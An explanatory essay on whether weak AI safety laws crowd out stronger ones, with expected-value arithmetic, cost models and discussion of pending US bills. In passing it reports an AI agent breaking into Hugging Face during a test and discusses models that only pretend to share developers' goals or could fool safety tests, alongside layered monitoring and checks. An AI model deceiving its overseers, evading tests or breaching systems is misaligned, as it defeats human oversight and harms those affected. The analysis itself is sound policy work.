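# How to evaluate whether weaker safety measures crowd out stronger ones

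## What it means for a weak safety measure to crowd out a strong one

People who want to lower the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) can campaign for different kinds of law. One kind requires AI developers to write and publish plans for keeping their most powerful models safe. California and New York have passed laws like this. Another kind gives a regulator the power to block a model it judges dangerous. In the US Congress, that power is still only a proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government stop the dangerous ones.

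A publishing law is easier to pass than a blocking power and probably removes less risk. That alone is no reason to oppose it, since some added safety is better than none. But if the publishing law makes the blocking power less likely, the public may end up less safe than if the publishing law had never passed. Researchers in climate policy, arms control and public health have studied the same problem for longer.

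### Terms

A safety measure is any rule, technique, practice or delay meant to lower the chance of a catastrophe. Weak and strong measures target the same risk, but a strong one removes more of it and usually imposes a greater burden. A measure is weak or strong only in comparison with another. A power to block models, for example, is stronger than a duty to publish plans but weaker than a ban. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation in November 2026 that included such a power, Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress must outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

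A weak safety measure crowds out a strong one if it makes it less likely that anyone adopts the strong one, or reduces the effort behind it. It crowds in the strong one if it makes adoption more likely. Both claims depend on what would have happened without the weak measure, so the order of events alone is little evidence for either. A strong law may fail to follow a weak one because it never had a chance of passing, and when one does follow, growing public worry may have produced both.

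Much of the disagreement over modest AI laws is about what would happen without them. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) responded to critics who opposed New York's bill because they wanted a better-drafted federal law. Salib saw some merit in their complaints about vague terms and thin enforcement budgets, but thought they would apply to almost any law. To justify rejecting the bill, a critic would have to describe the better law and give a reason to expect Congress to pass it. In June 2025 Salib saw no such reason, and predicted that defeating the bill would lead to a worse law or none. Congress still hasn't passed a better one. Salib's reasoning still holds, but with three serious bills under consideration, the chance that Congress will act is harder to dismiss than it was then.

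### Routes in both directions

A weak measure can displace a strong one in at least six ways:

- Advocates have only so much time, and hours that they spend on the weak measure are lost to the strong one.
- A developer or government will give up only so much money, speed or usefulness for safety (its safety budget), and the weak measure may use up part of it.
- Developers who believe that a system has become safer may use it more dangerously, which is called risk compensation.
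- Voters and politicians may feel that the weak measure has dealt with the problem.
- A weak law may contain a pre-emption clause, which stops other authorities from setting stricter rules.
- The weak measure may prevent warning incidents, the visible failures short of catastrophe that would have prompted stronger action.

A weak measure can also help bring about a stronger one. A modest law can set up an institution, such as a testing body, that a stricter law would need later. Duties to publish and report can reveal information about dangers that developers would otherwise keep to themselves. A law can also set a precedent. Salib expected other states to find it easier to copy one well-drafted statute than to write their own.

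Pre-emption is the easiest of these routes to check because it is written into the law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it net-negative as written because it would override so much state law (Bullock, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, made a similar criticism of a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model, and could not have set standards for what counts as safe. The draft would also have displaced state laws on frontier AI, so only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the pre-emption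 language was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

Legislators can keep federal rules without letting them displace stronger state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft that Bullock criticised, would have barred states from placing new substantive duties on developers in several areas, including outside audits and incident reports. In November 2026, one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline that would displace weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

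It is much harder to show that a weak measure crowds out a strong one by preventing warning incidents. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. Two days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu's office presented the bill in its press release as a response to that breach, among other things. Better containment at OpenAI might have prevented the breach and removed the occasion for the bill. But two days is a short time to write a bill, so the sponsors may well have been preparing it already. Broadband Breakfast also pointed out that the breach began inside a structured test of an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others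 and incidents outside such tests. If the breach helped the bill, it probably did so by alarming people rather than by exposing a gap that the bill would fill.

### The basic equation

The weak measure, W, reduces the probability of the catastrophe by w percentage points, and the strong measure, S, reduces it by s points. The s points include any reduction W would have achieved, so having both measures reduces the risk no more than having S alone. The probability that legislators adopt S is p₀ if W does not exist and p₁ if it does.

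Without W, the expected reduction in risk is p₀s. With W there are two cases. Legislators adopt S with probability p₁, and risk falls by s. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p₁, W works alone and risk falls by w. The expected reduction with W is therefore p₁s + w(1 − p₁). Subtracting the one from the other gives

value of W = w(1 − p₁) − (p₀ − p₁)s

The term w(1 − p₁) is the direct benefit, which counts only where S fails, and (p₀ − p₁)s is the loss from displacement.

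Suppose W removes 1 point, S removes 10, and S has a 20% chance of being adopted once W is in place. W's direct benefit counts only if S is not adopted, so it is 1 × 0.80, or 0.8 points. Each percentage point that W takes off the chance of S reduces the expected benefit by 0.1 points. W therefore does net harm if it lowers that chance by more than 8 percentage points, meaning that S would have had a better than 28% chance without W.

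Sometimes the two measures' benefits add together. For example, a law that protects whistleblowers might still catch problems that a regulator with blocking powers would miss. W then keeps its full benefit whether or not S passes, so its value becomes w − (p₀ − p₁)s and the break-even drop is w/s, here 10 percentage points. If the benefits partly overlap, the break-even drop lies between this figure and the one for full overlap.

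| Chance of S with W in place | Break-even drop if S includes W's benefit | Break-even drop if the benefits add |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 20% | 8 points | 10 points |
| 40% | 6 points | 10 points |
| 80% | 2 points | 10 points |

With these numbers, if S had less than a 10% chance to begin with, W cannot do net harm even if it reduces that chance to zero. This is the arithmetic behind Salib's advice to take the measure that is available now. When S is likely, W adds little benefit, so a small drop in S's chance is enough for W to do net harm.

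The ratio between the measures' effects matters at least as much. If S removes 50 points and W still removes 1, the tolerable drop in S's chances at p₁ = 20% shrinks from 8 percentage points to 1.6. No one can forecast a bill's chances that precisely. If W instead crowds S in, a rise of 1.6 points would double W's value. Anyone who thinks S is vastly better than W should therefore care mostly about whether W makes S more or less likely, and only slightly about W's direct effect.

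Political theory offers one reason p₁ could fall below p₀ even if nobody tires of the subject. *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) models bargaining in which today's agreement becomes tomorrow's status quo. A politician with a veto compares each new proposal with the status quo, so a modest improvement now can make it easier to refuse a large one later. In the model, today's agenda setter takes whatever reform is available, but holds back if future proposers and veto holders are likely to be aligned, whether for reform or against it. The choice depends on a forecast of who will hold power, and a campaigner may have no better forecast than anyone else.

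The equation also assumes that w is positive, which it may not be. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Either can invest in safety, and they share the revenue. A simple case of the model, with the revenue split fixed in advance, shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 4 of revenue, which the firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each firm adds 1 unit, so the product has 2 units of safety and the developer makes a profit of 3, which is its revenue of 4 minus its cost of 1.

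Now suppose a regulator requires 1.8 units, from the specialist only. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must supply all 1.8 units, at a cost of 3.24 against revenue of 3.60. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it complies. The developer collects 3.60 for no effort, more than the 3 it earned without the rule. The weak rule has crowded out the developer's voluntary effort, and the finished product is less safe than it was with no rule. Any floor between 1.5 and 2 has this effect.

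In an example with three specialist firms, Laufer and colleagues found that setting a minimum safety standard for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields. Suitable minimums for both the developer and the specialists avoided this problem. These results depend on assumed cost curves and concern rules that don't cover the developer, whereas a requirement that developers publish safety plans does.

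### Dickens's case for weak rules and for stronger ones

Michael Dickens (2026) concludes in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* that weak AI rules are good and strong ones are a lot better. Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and by that standard nearly all the AI rules legislators have passed are weak.

The direct benefits of weaker measures seem small. Mandatory testing might catch a catastrophic flaw, but an AI able to kill everyone could probably fool the test, and requiring developers to shut down a model that looked too dangerous would go far beyond any law in force at the time. Dickens rated compulsory publication of safety plans a minor win. Most leading developers already publish plans, and some might meet a legal duty with plans that commit them to nothing. There is more hope that weaker measures will crowd in stronger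 ones by making them easier to adopt. Monitoring developers or their hardware could lay the groundwork for a ban, which would need such monitoring. Published tests and protected whistleblowers could reveal a warning incident, and politicians who have passed one AI law may find the next less strange.

Dickens weighed this against the time advocates lose and the chance that politicians will ask why they need more rules when they already have some. But backing a weak bill does not always take time away from stronger measures. The California and New York bills had no stronger rival, so an organisation that issued a statement of support did not displace anything. At worst, it confused a few followers who had thought it wanted a global halt.

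What p₀ stands for in the equation depends on the decision. For a group deciding whether to sign a statement, p₀ is the chance of S given the work the group will do for S anyway. For a group deciding how to spend a year, it is the chance of S if the group spends the whole year working for it, which may be noticeably higher. A group can therefore be right to sign a statement supporting a bill but wrong to spend a year campaigning for it. Dickens accordingly welcomes weak rules but would put extra effort into strong ones, partly because there may not be much time left.

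The argument that a weak measure can't crowd out a stronger one that doesn't yet exist is sound when the concern is advocates' time. It is weaker for the other routes, because a law can satisfy the public or pre-empt the states before anyone has drafted the bill it displaces. Two of the three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues described came out about six months after Dickens wrote. The state laws did not stop legislators from proposing them, but that doesn't show whether the laws made the bills more or less likely to pass.

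Dickens conceded that the evidence on such later effects is unclear. A brief literature search found some weak rules that were followed by strong ones and others that were not, with no good way to tell cause from coincidence. The most rigorous work it found was a 1983 meta-analysis of the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a large one. The results were mixed, and the effect was sometimes reversed. Small personal requests also differ from legislation, and survey experiments on policy support are a closer match. If ignorance means treating p₀ and p₁ as equal on average, W keeps its direct benefit and Dickens's verdict on weak rules follows. But a reader who suspects that weak rules breed complacency can reverse that verdict by assuming that W makes the strong measure only slightly less likely. The reduction needed is 8 percentage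 points if the strong measure is ten times better than W, and 1.6 if it is fifty times better.

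## Measuring how much risk a measure removes and what it costs

The break-even figures above assume that we know w and s, the points of risk that the weak and the strong measure remove. To estimate each one, an evaluator has to name a specific failure and then estimate its probability without the measure, the share of cases the measure would stop, and how long the measure would keep working.

### From a named failure to a number

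"A catastrophe from AI" is too vague to forecast well. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a narrower event, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They estimated the annual risk in 2028 and how it would change with more capable language models and with various safeguards. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models reached several levels of skill, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

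The models account for 1.2 of the 1.5 points of annual risk, so a safeguard that only stops them from helping can't remove more than 1.2 points a year. If it stops half of the cases the models add, it removes 0.6. Over five years, a risk of 1.5% a year adds up to 7.3% and a risk of 0.9% a year to 4.4%, so this safeguard removes 2.9 points if it keeps working for all five years. If people learn to get around it after the first year, it removes only 0.6.

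Researchers can test some steps in such an estimate. In 2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the result. The Institute's paper, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, reports that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After the participants saw the result and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the epidemic risk moved closer together, and most fell slightly. They also expected that if a future trial showed a fivefold gain in skill, the risk would only double. A safeguard that halves the help people get from a model may therefore remove much less than half of the added danger. The trial could not measure how often someone with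 the skill to start an epidemic would try to, so that step still relies on judgement.

### Points and percentages

A measure that halves a 20% risk removes 10 percentage points, while one that halves a 2% risk removes 1. The choice of unit can also change which of two reductions looks larger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer during the months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts. In the model, moving computing power into safety research early in that period cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. The drop from 75% is larger in percentage points (24 against 11) but smaller as a share of the starting risk (32% against 44%).

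In both cases, the policy roughly halves the hazard, which is the month-by-month danger added up over the whole period. When the danger is high, this reduces the probability of catastrophe by less than half, because a catastrophe can happen only once and a world that escapes it in one month may well suffer it in a later one. Both starting risks are assumptions, so Gan's figures show how the policy would work in two hypothetical worlds but give no evidence about which one we live in.

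In the crowding-out equation, w and s must both be in points and measured from the same starting level of risk. If an advocate describes the weak measure as "cutting risk by a third" and the strong one as "removing five points", the two can't be compared until the first figure is converted to points.

### Measures that overlap

Suppose that testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards would each halve a 20% risk on its own. Testing reduces the risk to 10%. If monitoring fails independently of testing, it stops half of the cases that testing misses, and the risk falls to 5%. Together they remove 15 percentage points. If monitoring fails in exactly the cases where testing fails, it adds nothing, and together they remove 10 points. If monitoring stops a fifth of the cases that testing misses, together they remove 12.

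The benefits of two measures add up only when the measures stop different cases, so they don't add up even when failures are independent. This matters most when one measure is very strong. Suppose W halves a 20% risk, S cuts it by nine-tenths, and their failures are independent. W alone removes 10 percentage points, but once S has reduced the risk to 2%, W removes only 1 more. That is close to the case in which S includes everything W does, which has the smaller break-even drops.

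The chances of escaping separate dangers multiply in the same way. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use estimates for the next century of 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for nuclear war. The chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, so the combined risk is 17%, not the 18% you would get by adding the three risks.

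Engineers often recommend layers of protection without working out what each is worth, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes. With many layers, the estimated risk depends mainly on whether they are assumed to fail independently. If they do, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their separate miss rates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the other nine add nothing to the first and the risk is still 10%. Even if only one case in a hundred defeats every layer, the combined failure rate is at least 1%, a hundred million times higher than under independence.

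Dung and Mai then checked seven techniques for aligning AI with human intentions against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are cheap: training a model on feedback from people, on feedback from another AI, or under the supervision of a weaker model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including models that only pretend to share their developers' goals and tasks whose results are as hard to check as to produce. Two costly designs avoid most of these weaknesses. One is an AI that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own, and the other is an AI that learns from a human who breaks every hard task into simpler ones. Both are vulnerable to another of the seven conditions, that developers may refuse to pay for them.

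The analysis is a chart based on reasoning, not an experiment. Two techniques that share a weakness can still fail on different occasions. But a developer who adds a third cheap technique to two others has little reason to expect as much benefit from it as it would bring alone.

### What a measure costs

Safety measures can sacrifice usefulness as well as money. Dung and Mai point out that a rule against building anything more capable than the AI of 2010 would be very safe, but hardly anyone would accept it because it would give up too much usefulness.

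Computing power and delay are harder to value because a developer can trade one for the other. In Gan's model, 50% of computing power initially goes to capability research, which makes AI models more powerful, 45% to serving customers, and 5% to safety. If extra safety research takes computing power from customers, they lose services immediately but get better models on schedule, whereas taking it from capability research delays those models but preserves current services.

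In the model, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of its computing power, so halving research's share of computing power slows it by only about 29%. Slower research lowers risk by giving safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also raises risk because people live with each dangerous AI model for longer.

Gan measures both options by the services customers lose. In the baseline, customers lose less when the computing power is taken from them if they can use more than 63.5% of it once capability research ends, because they then benefit a lot from that research finishing early. Below that level, capability research should give up computing power too. The policy that removed 24 points of risk in one case and 11 in the other had a budget of 11.5% of customers' services over the period, or about two months' worth. Removing each point therefore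 takes about twice as much service from customers in the less dangerous world.

The resources a measure uses also include political effort, which economic models seldom count. This effort includes campaign staff, legislators' attention and, increasingly, election spending. Shortly before the US midterm elections, Curi (2026) reported on that spending in *AI safety money floods into political races*. The best way to value an hour of a campaigner's time is by what it would have achieved for another measure.

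These burdens fall on different people, which affects whether one measure can displace another. A duty to publish safety plans requires some staff time from a developer but may require a year of work from campaigners. A regulator's power to block models could delay the developer by months. The publishing duty uses hardly any of the developer's safety budget, so if it crowds out the blocking power by using up resources, the resource is probably the campaigners' time.

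### When the average cost misleads

An expensive safety measure can add little to a developer's total costs if the developer applies it only to the riskiest actions. The standard objection to expensive measures is that a developer who adopts them will lose customers to one who does not. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, replies that this assumes the developer applies the measure to everything its systems do. Suppose an AI company uses checks that multiply the cost of an action by 100, but only on the riskiest 0.1% of actions. Out of every 1,000 actions, 999 still cost 1 unit and one costs 100, so the total rises from 1,000 units to 1,099, an increase of about 10%.

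The checks could use much more computing power to supervise each action, or a separate model that its makers had vetted more heavily. Gooen expects frontier AI development and deployment to be among the first candidates for them.

The 10% figure holds only if risky actions would otherwise cost no more than ordinary ones. But some risky actions, such as building a new AI model, take far more computing power than answering a question. If the riskiest 0.1% of actions already account for 1% of a company's costs, making them a hundred times more expensive nearly doubles its total costs.

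How much safety the company gets for its money depends on how concentrated the risk is. If the selected actions account for 90% of the risk and the checks stop 90% of the failures among them, the policy removes 81% of the risk. If they account for only 10%, the same spending removes 9%. Gooen concedes that risk could be too widely spread for the idea to work, but doesn't expect this if developers make a decent effort, though Gooen offers no measurements to settle the question.

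The company must also be able to tell which actions are risky. A commenter asked whether the "top fraction" meant the riskiest requests or the most capable models. One answer in the discussion was to rank actions by the importance of the task, so that work on a live database would rank high, and work on one that serves a nuclear weapons programme would rank highest. Importance is easier to see than risk, but the two aren't the same. False alarms are expensive too. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary actions would send about ten extra actions in every thousand to the expensive checks, more than doubling the total cost.

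Gooen's other suggestion avoids some of this guesswork. A developer could let only heavily checked AI systems touch the most sensitive parts of its work, much as companies let only a few trusted employees use their bank accounts and have everyone else send a request. That should work well for dangers the developer can list in advance, such as the breach of Hugging Face, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. It would work less well against an AI that pursued a harmful goal through many ordinary-looking steps outside the protected area.

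If the risk turns out to be concentrated in a few actions, using a strong measure on those and a weak one on the rest could fit within the same safety budget. Evaluators would miss this option if they calculated the strong measure's average cost as though it applied to every action.

### How much society should be willing to pay

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of a statistical life, a figure that US agencies already use. Economists derive it from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death, and it comes to about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the US produces per person in a year (about $85,000).

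That sum buys protection for the rest of a person's life, so Jones spreads it out. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, the cost comes to 5% to 10% of income a year. But this would be the price of removing the risk completely, and real spending may remove only some of it.

Jones therefore adds assumptions about how well spending works. At the baseline, AI poses a one-time extinction risk of 1% at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of the removable risk, and each further year's GDP would halve what remained of it. Under these assumptions, and without counting any benefit to future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This totals about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

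| Change to Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| The starting risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable part, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away, not 10 | 10.2% |
| Future generations count modestly | 29.5% |

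The recommended budget can also fall to zero. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent under the baseline assumptions brings about three dollars of benefit. If spending were only a fifth as effective, that dollar would bring 60 cents and the best budget would be zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations in which the starting risk ranged from 0% to 2% and spending ranged from useless to almost perfectly effective. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

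A popular summary of the paper, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) by the forum user Impatient_Longtermist (2025), gives the result as 1 to 8% of GDP a year. That range combines a level that most of the simulations reach with the average over all of them. Both figures depend on the ranges Jones chose for effectiveness, which nobody has measured. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a higher figure, at least 10% of consumption every year even for someone who thinks the risk is very low, but in their comparison the payment buys complete safety.

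Actual spending is far lower. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety work, most of them charitable. Their grants add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion or so for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and the largest entry for 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks. Government-backed programmes are small by comparison. The Alignment Project, set up by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and partners, has £27 million in total. Goldman Sachs estimated worldwide investment in AI for 2026 at about $1.02 trillion, as reported in Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* (2026), which is around $550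 for every dollar of expected safety grants.

The gap is real, but grants don't include what developers spend on making their own models safe. Jones also counts more than budgeted money as spending, drawing on the pandemic, when the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly through lost economic activity. By that standard, income lost by delaying the release of new models would count as spending on safety.

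Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to a specific package, which would fund ten years of work against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters for less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so the package would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At a cautious $7 million per life, discounted by 7% a year for a decade, those lives are worth $646 billion, more than the package would cost.

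The 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement, which the two defend as a low bar because the package would need to prevent a catastrophe in only one out of a thousand possible versions of the coming decade. But the test covers the whole package. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the package could pass even if its AI measures achieved nothing.

Under the paper's assumptions, society could afford both weak and strong measures many times over. The measures compete because the people who pay for them, especially developers, set much lower spending limits.

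### Choosing without an absolute estimate

A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post objected that some charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the official value US policymakers place on an American life. The reply was that Jones had deliberately used the US standard. Both are right, because a benefit can be worth its price even when the same money would buy more elsewhere.

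That distinction is central to *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a post that the charity evaluator SoGive commissioned. In its example, someone who values a pair of headphones at $6,000 has no reason to pay that much if an excellent pair costs under $500. A funder who wants to reduce existential risk should likewise look for the cheapest reduction available. Randomised trials can't find it, since there is only one world to experiment on. The post therefore recommends rougher methods, including fixed thresholds and, more tentatively, direct comparisons between projects.

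The low threshold is about $5.4 million for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed. This estimate is based on a scenario in which funders spend their entire budget of an estimated $3 billion to $15 billion and eliminate a risk of 7% to 30%. A project that costs less than this per hundredth of a point deserves enthusiastic funding. The high threshold is about $3 billion per hundredth of a point, based on a scenario in which 10 to 100 million paid workers spend 5 to 50 years reducing the risk from certainty to zero. A project that costs more than that is probably a waste of money.

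Most proposals could fall between these two prices, which differ by a factor of more than 500. As a benchmark within that gap, the post estimates that technical AI safety research has so far cost between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per hundredth of a point, a range too wide to narrow the gap much. SoGive doubted several of the inputs. The low threshold also changes as new funding arrives, and the grants Manifund expects for 2026 alone are a sizeable fraction of the funding the post assumed.

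The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same package, as Shulman and Thornley's shows. If it removes 0.1 points for $400 billion, each hundredth of a point costs $40 billion, about 13 times the high threshold. Their best guess is that it removes 0.5 points, which lowers the cost to $8 billion per hundredth. The comparison with the threshold is inexact because they count any catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, while the post considers extinction. Still, a government could reasonably buy a package that a private funder looking for bargains should turn down.

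Comparing projects in pairs avoids dollar values. An evaluator asks several people how many times more valuable one project is than another and places the answers on a common scale. For crowding out, the resulting ratio is almost all an evaluator needs to know about the size of the effects. If S includes W's benefit, the break-even drop in the chance of getting S is (w/s)(1 − p₁). People who agree that S is ten times as good as W can calculate this drop even if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%.

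A ranking does not show whether even the top project is worth its cost or does any good at all. The post's author worries that the AI safety community may have done net harm by drawing less scrupulous people's attention to how powerful AI could become. If so, a project could match the benchmark and still make things worse. Pairwise ratings also treat each project separately, so the top two may stop the same failures.

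The ratio also doesn't measure how W changes the chance of S. W could lower that chance by 2 percentage points or by 15, depending on how developers, voters and legislators react.

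## How much developers will pay for safety, and what changes the amount

If a developer's safety budget is fixed, a weak measure can use up resources that a strong one needs. If the budget can change, whether the weak measure crowds out the strong one depends largely on what changes the budget, and the weak measure may itself be one of the causes.

### Better techniques and bigger budgets

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by Buck Shlegeris, describes a developer who will give up only a limited amount of an AI system's usefulness to make it safer. Safety can improve if researchers invent techniques that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness, or if someone gets the developer to give up more. A developer willing to give up slightly more can add extra safeguards, while one willing to give up far more could decide not to train or release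 a model whose risks it can't control.

One way to measure usefulness is to compare how fast the developer progresses towards its goals with how fast it would progress if it ignored the danger from its own AI. A safeguard that takes up staff time and computing power might set the developer back as much as slowing everything down by 20%.

The model suits a developer who is reasonable but rushed. This developer shares the values and beliefs of the person pressing for safety, but has a competitor a year behind and thinks it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. It slows down where doing so adds the most safety, so better safety techniques help it directly. Even research that makes its AI models more capable can help, because a developer with a longer lead can use more of that time for safety. Shlegeris expects this effect to be weaker in practice, since advances spread to competitors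 through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

A larger safety budget is less clearly desirable for this developer, because its choices affect both the danger from its own AI and the danger from its competitor's. If it already balances the two correctly, pressing it to go slower would increase the danger from the competitor's AI by more than it reduced the danger from its own. Better techniques would still help, as would better evidence about either danger.

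The model can also fit a developer that cares less about catastrophe, if people who care more have some power over the developer. For example, valuable employees might threaten to leave, and the company might then agree to whatever changes they wanted, up to a certain total cost. The employees would pick the changes that removed the most risk for that cost, and they could check from the inside that the company kept its word. The budget would grow if more employees joined in, or if new evidence convinced the company that the danger was larger than it had thought.

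### When outsiders judge safety differently

A company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may not be the cheapest way to reduce risk. Outside assessors who must justify their findings to an important audience will focus on dangers they can explain to that audience, and the company will work on those dangers. Legislators have to name the required measures in advance, choose ones that inspectors can verify and get them passed despite industry lobbying. Shlegeris thinks cases like these may matter more than the ones the model fits.

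A law that capped the risk itself would make the model apply again, because companies would then look for the cheapest ways to stay under the cap. Shlegeris doubts that governments will pass one that works. Companies may well impose a 10% or 20% chance of an AI takeover each year, and a government that believed those figures would do something much more drastic than decide which of them to allow. So if a company officially meets a risk threshold, Shlegeris would sooner suspect that the assessment is wrong than that the threshold is too high.

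When public pressure affects how much speed a company will give up for safety, a weaker measure can crowd out a stronger one by relieving that pressure. Suppose a company would give up 9% of its speed to end a public outcry, which would be enough to adopt a measure that removes 6 points of risk. If a detailed safety report ends the outcry and slows the company by only 1%, the company keeps the other 8%. The report has displaced the stronger measure, even though the company could have adopted both. An evaluator who looked only at how much the report slowed the company would have judged it harmless.

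Shlegeris suggests two ways to deal with such companies. Advocates can campaign for particular actions, ranked by how much effort it would take to win them, or they can try to make the company keener to reduce risk in general and then take care that it doesn't waste the effort on safety theatre. Techniques that outsiders can test are especially valuable, because they may work even if the company isn't sincere.

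### A budget of 10%

Suppose a developer will give up to 10% of its speed for safety. Measure A slows it by 2% and removes 2 points of risk, while measure B slows it by 9% and removes 6. The measures stop different failures, so their benefits add up, but using both would slow the developer by 11%, which is more than it will accept.

A removes 1 point of risk for each 1% of speed lost, while B removes only two-thirds of a point. A developer who ranks measures by this ratio therefore adopts A first. That leaves 8% of speed to give up, but B requires 9%, so the developer removes 2 points of risk when it could have removed 6 by adopting B alone.

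The ranking fails because B is all or nothing. If the developer could apply B to part of its work for a proportional benefit, the remaining 8% would cover eight-ninths of it. That would remove 5.3 points, or 7.3 together with A, which is more than B alone would remove. Some strong measures can be divided like this, including the expensive checks that Gooen would use only on the riskiest actions, but a decision not to release a model can't be. When a measure can't be divided, the developer should compare whole combinations of measures that fit the budget.

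Now suppose the developer has adopted A, and the budget changes for unrelated reasons before it decides on B.

| Final budget | Risk removed with A | Risk removed without A | Effect of adopting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to just under 9% | 2 points | 0 points | 2 points better |
| 9% to just under 11% | 2 points | 6 points | 4 points worse |
| 11% or more | 8 points | 6 points | 2 points better |

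A is a mistake only if the final budget is between 9% and 11%. Below that range, the developer could not have afforded B even without A, and above it, the developer can afford both. With a budget of 10%, the developer could therefore afford both if someone persuaded it to raise the budget to 11%, or if a researcher cut B's cost from 9% to 8%.

The developer may have to choose before it knows the final budget. If q is the chance that the budget will be between 9% and 11%, the expected effect of adopting A is 2(1 − q) − 4q, or 2 − 6q, which is positive if q is below one-third. The crowding-out equation for measures whose benefits add gives the same answer. Adopting A lowers the chance of getting B by q, and the break-even drop is w/s, here 2/6.

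Adopting A can also change the budget. A budget of 12% might have covered both measures, but once A is in place, managers may decide they have done their share and cut the budget to 10%, which is too little to include B. Or managers may find A less trouble than they feared and raise the budget from 10% to 11%, which is enough to add B.

If the developer can stop using A and recover the 2%, it can still switch to B later. A permanently blocks B only if something such as a law or contract keeps A in place, or if the developer can't recover what it gave up for A, as with time lost to a delay.

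### Work that companies would have paid for anyway

Companies have commercial reasons to make their products safer. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files damages its maker's reputation and may lead to a lawsuit or a new regulation. A company will keep paying to prevent such failures until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable.

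Suppose a company is willing to fund $100 million of safety work a year. If a charity pays for $20 million of the same work, the company needs to fund only $80 million and can spend the other $20 million on capabilities. The total amount of safety work then stays the same, and the charity has in effect paid for capability research. Similarly, in Laufer and colleagues' model, a rule for one firm led another to cut its voluntary effort.

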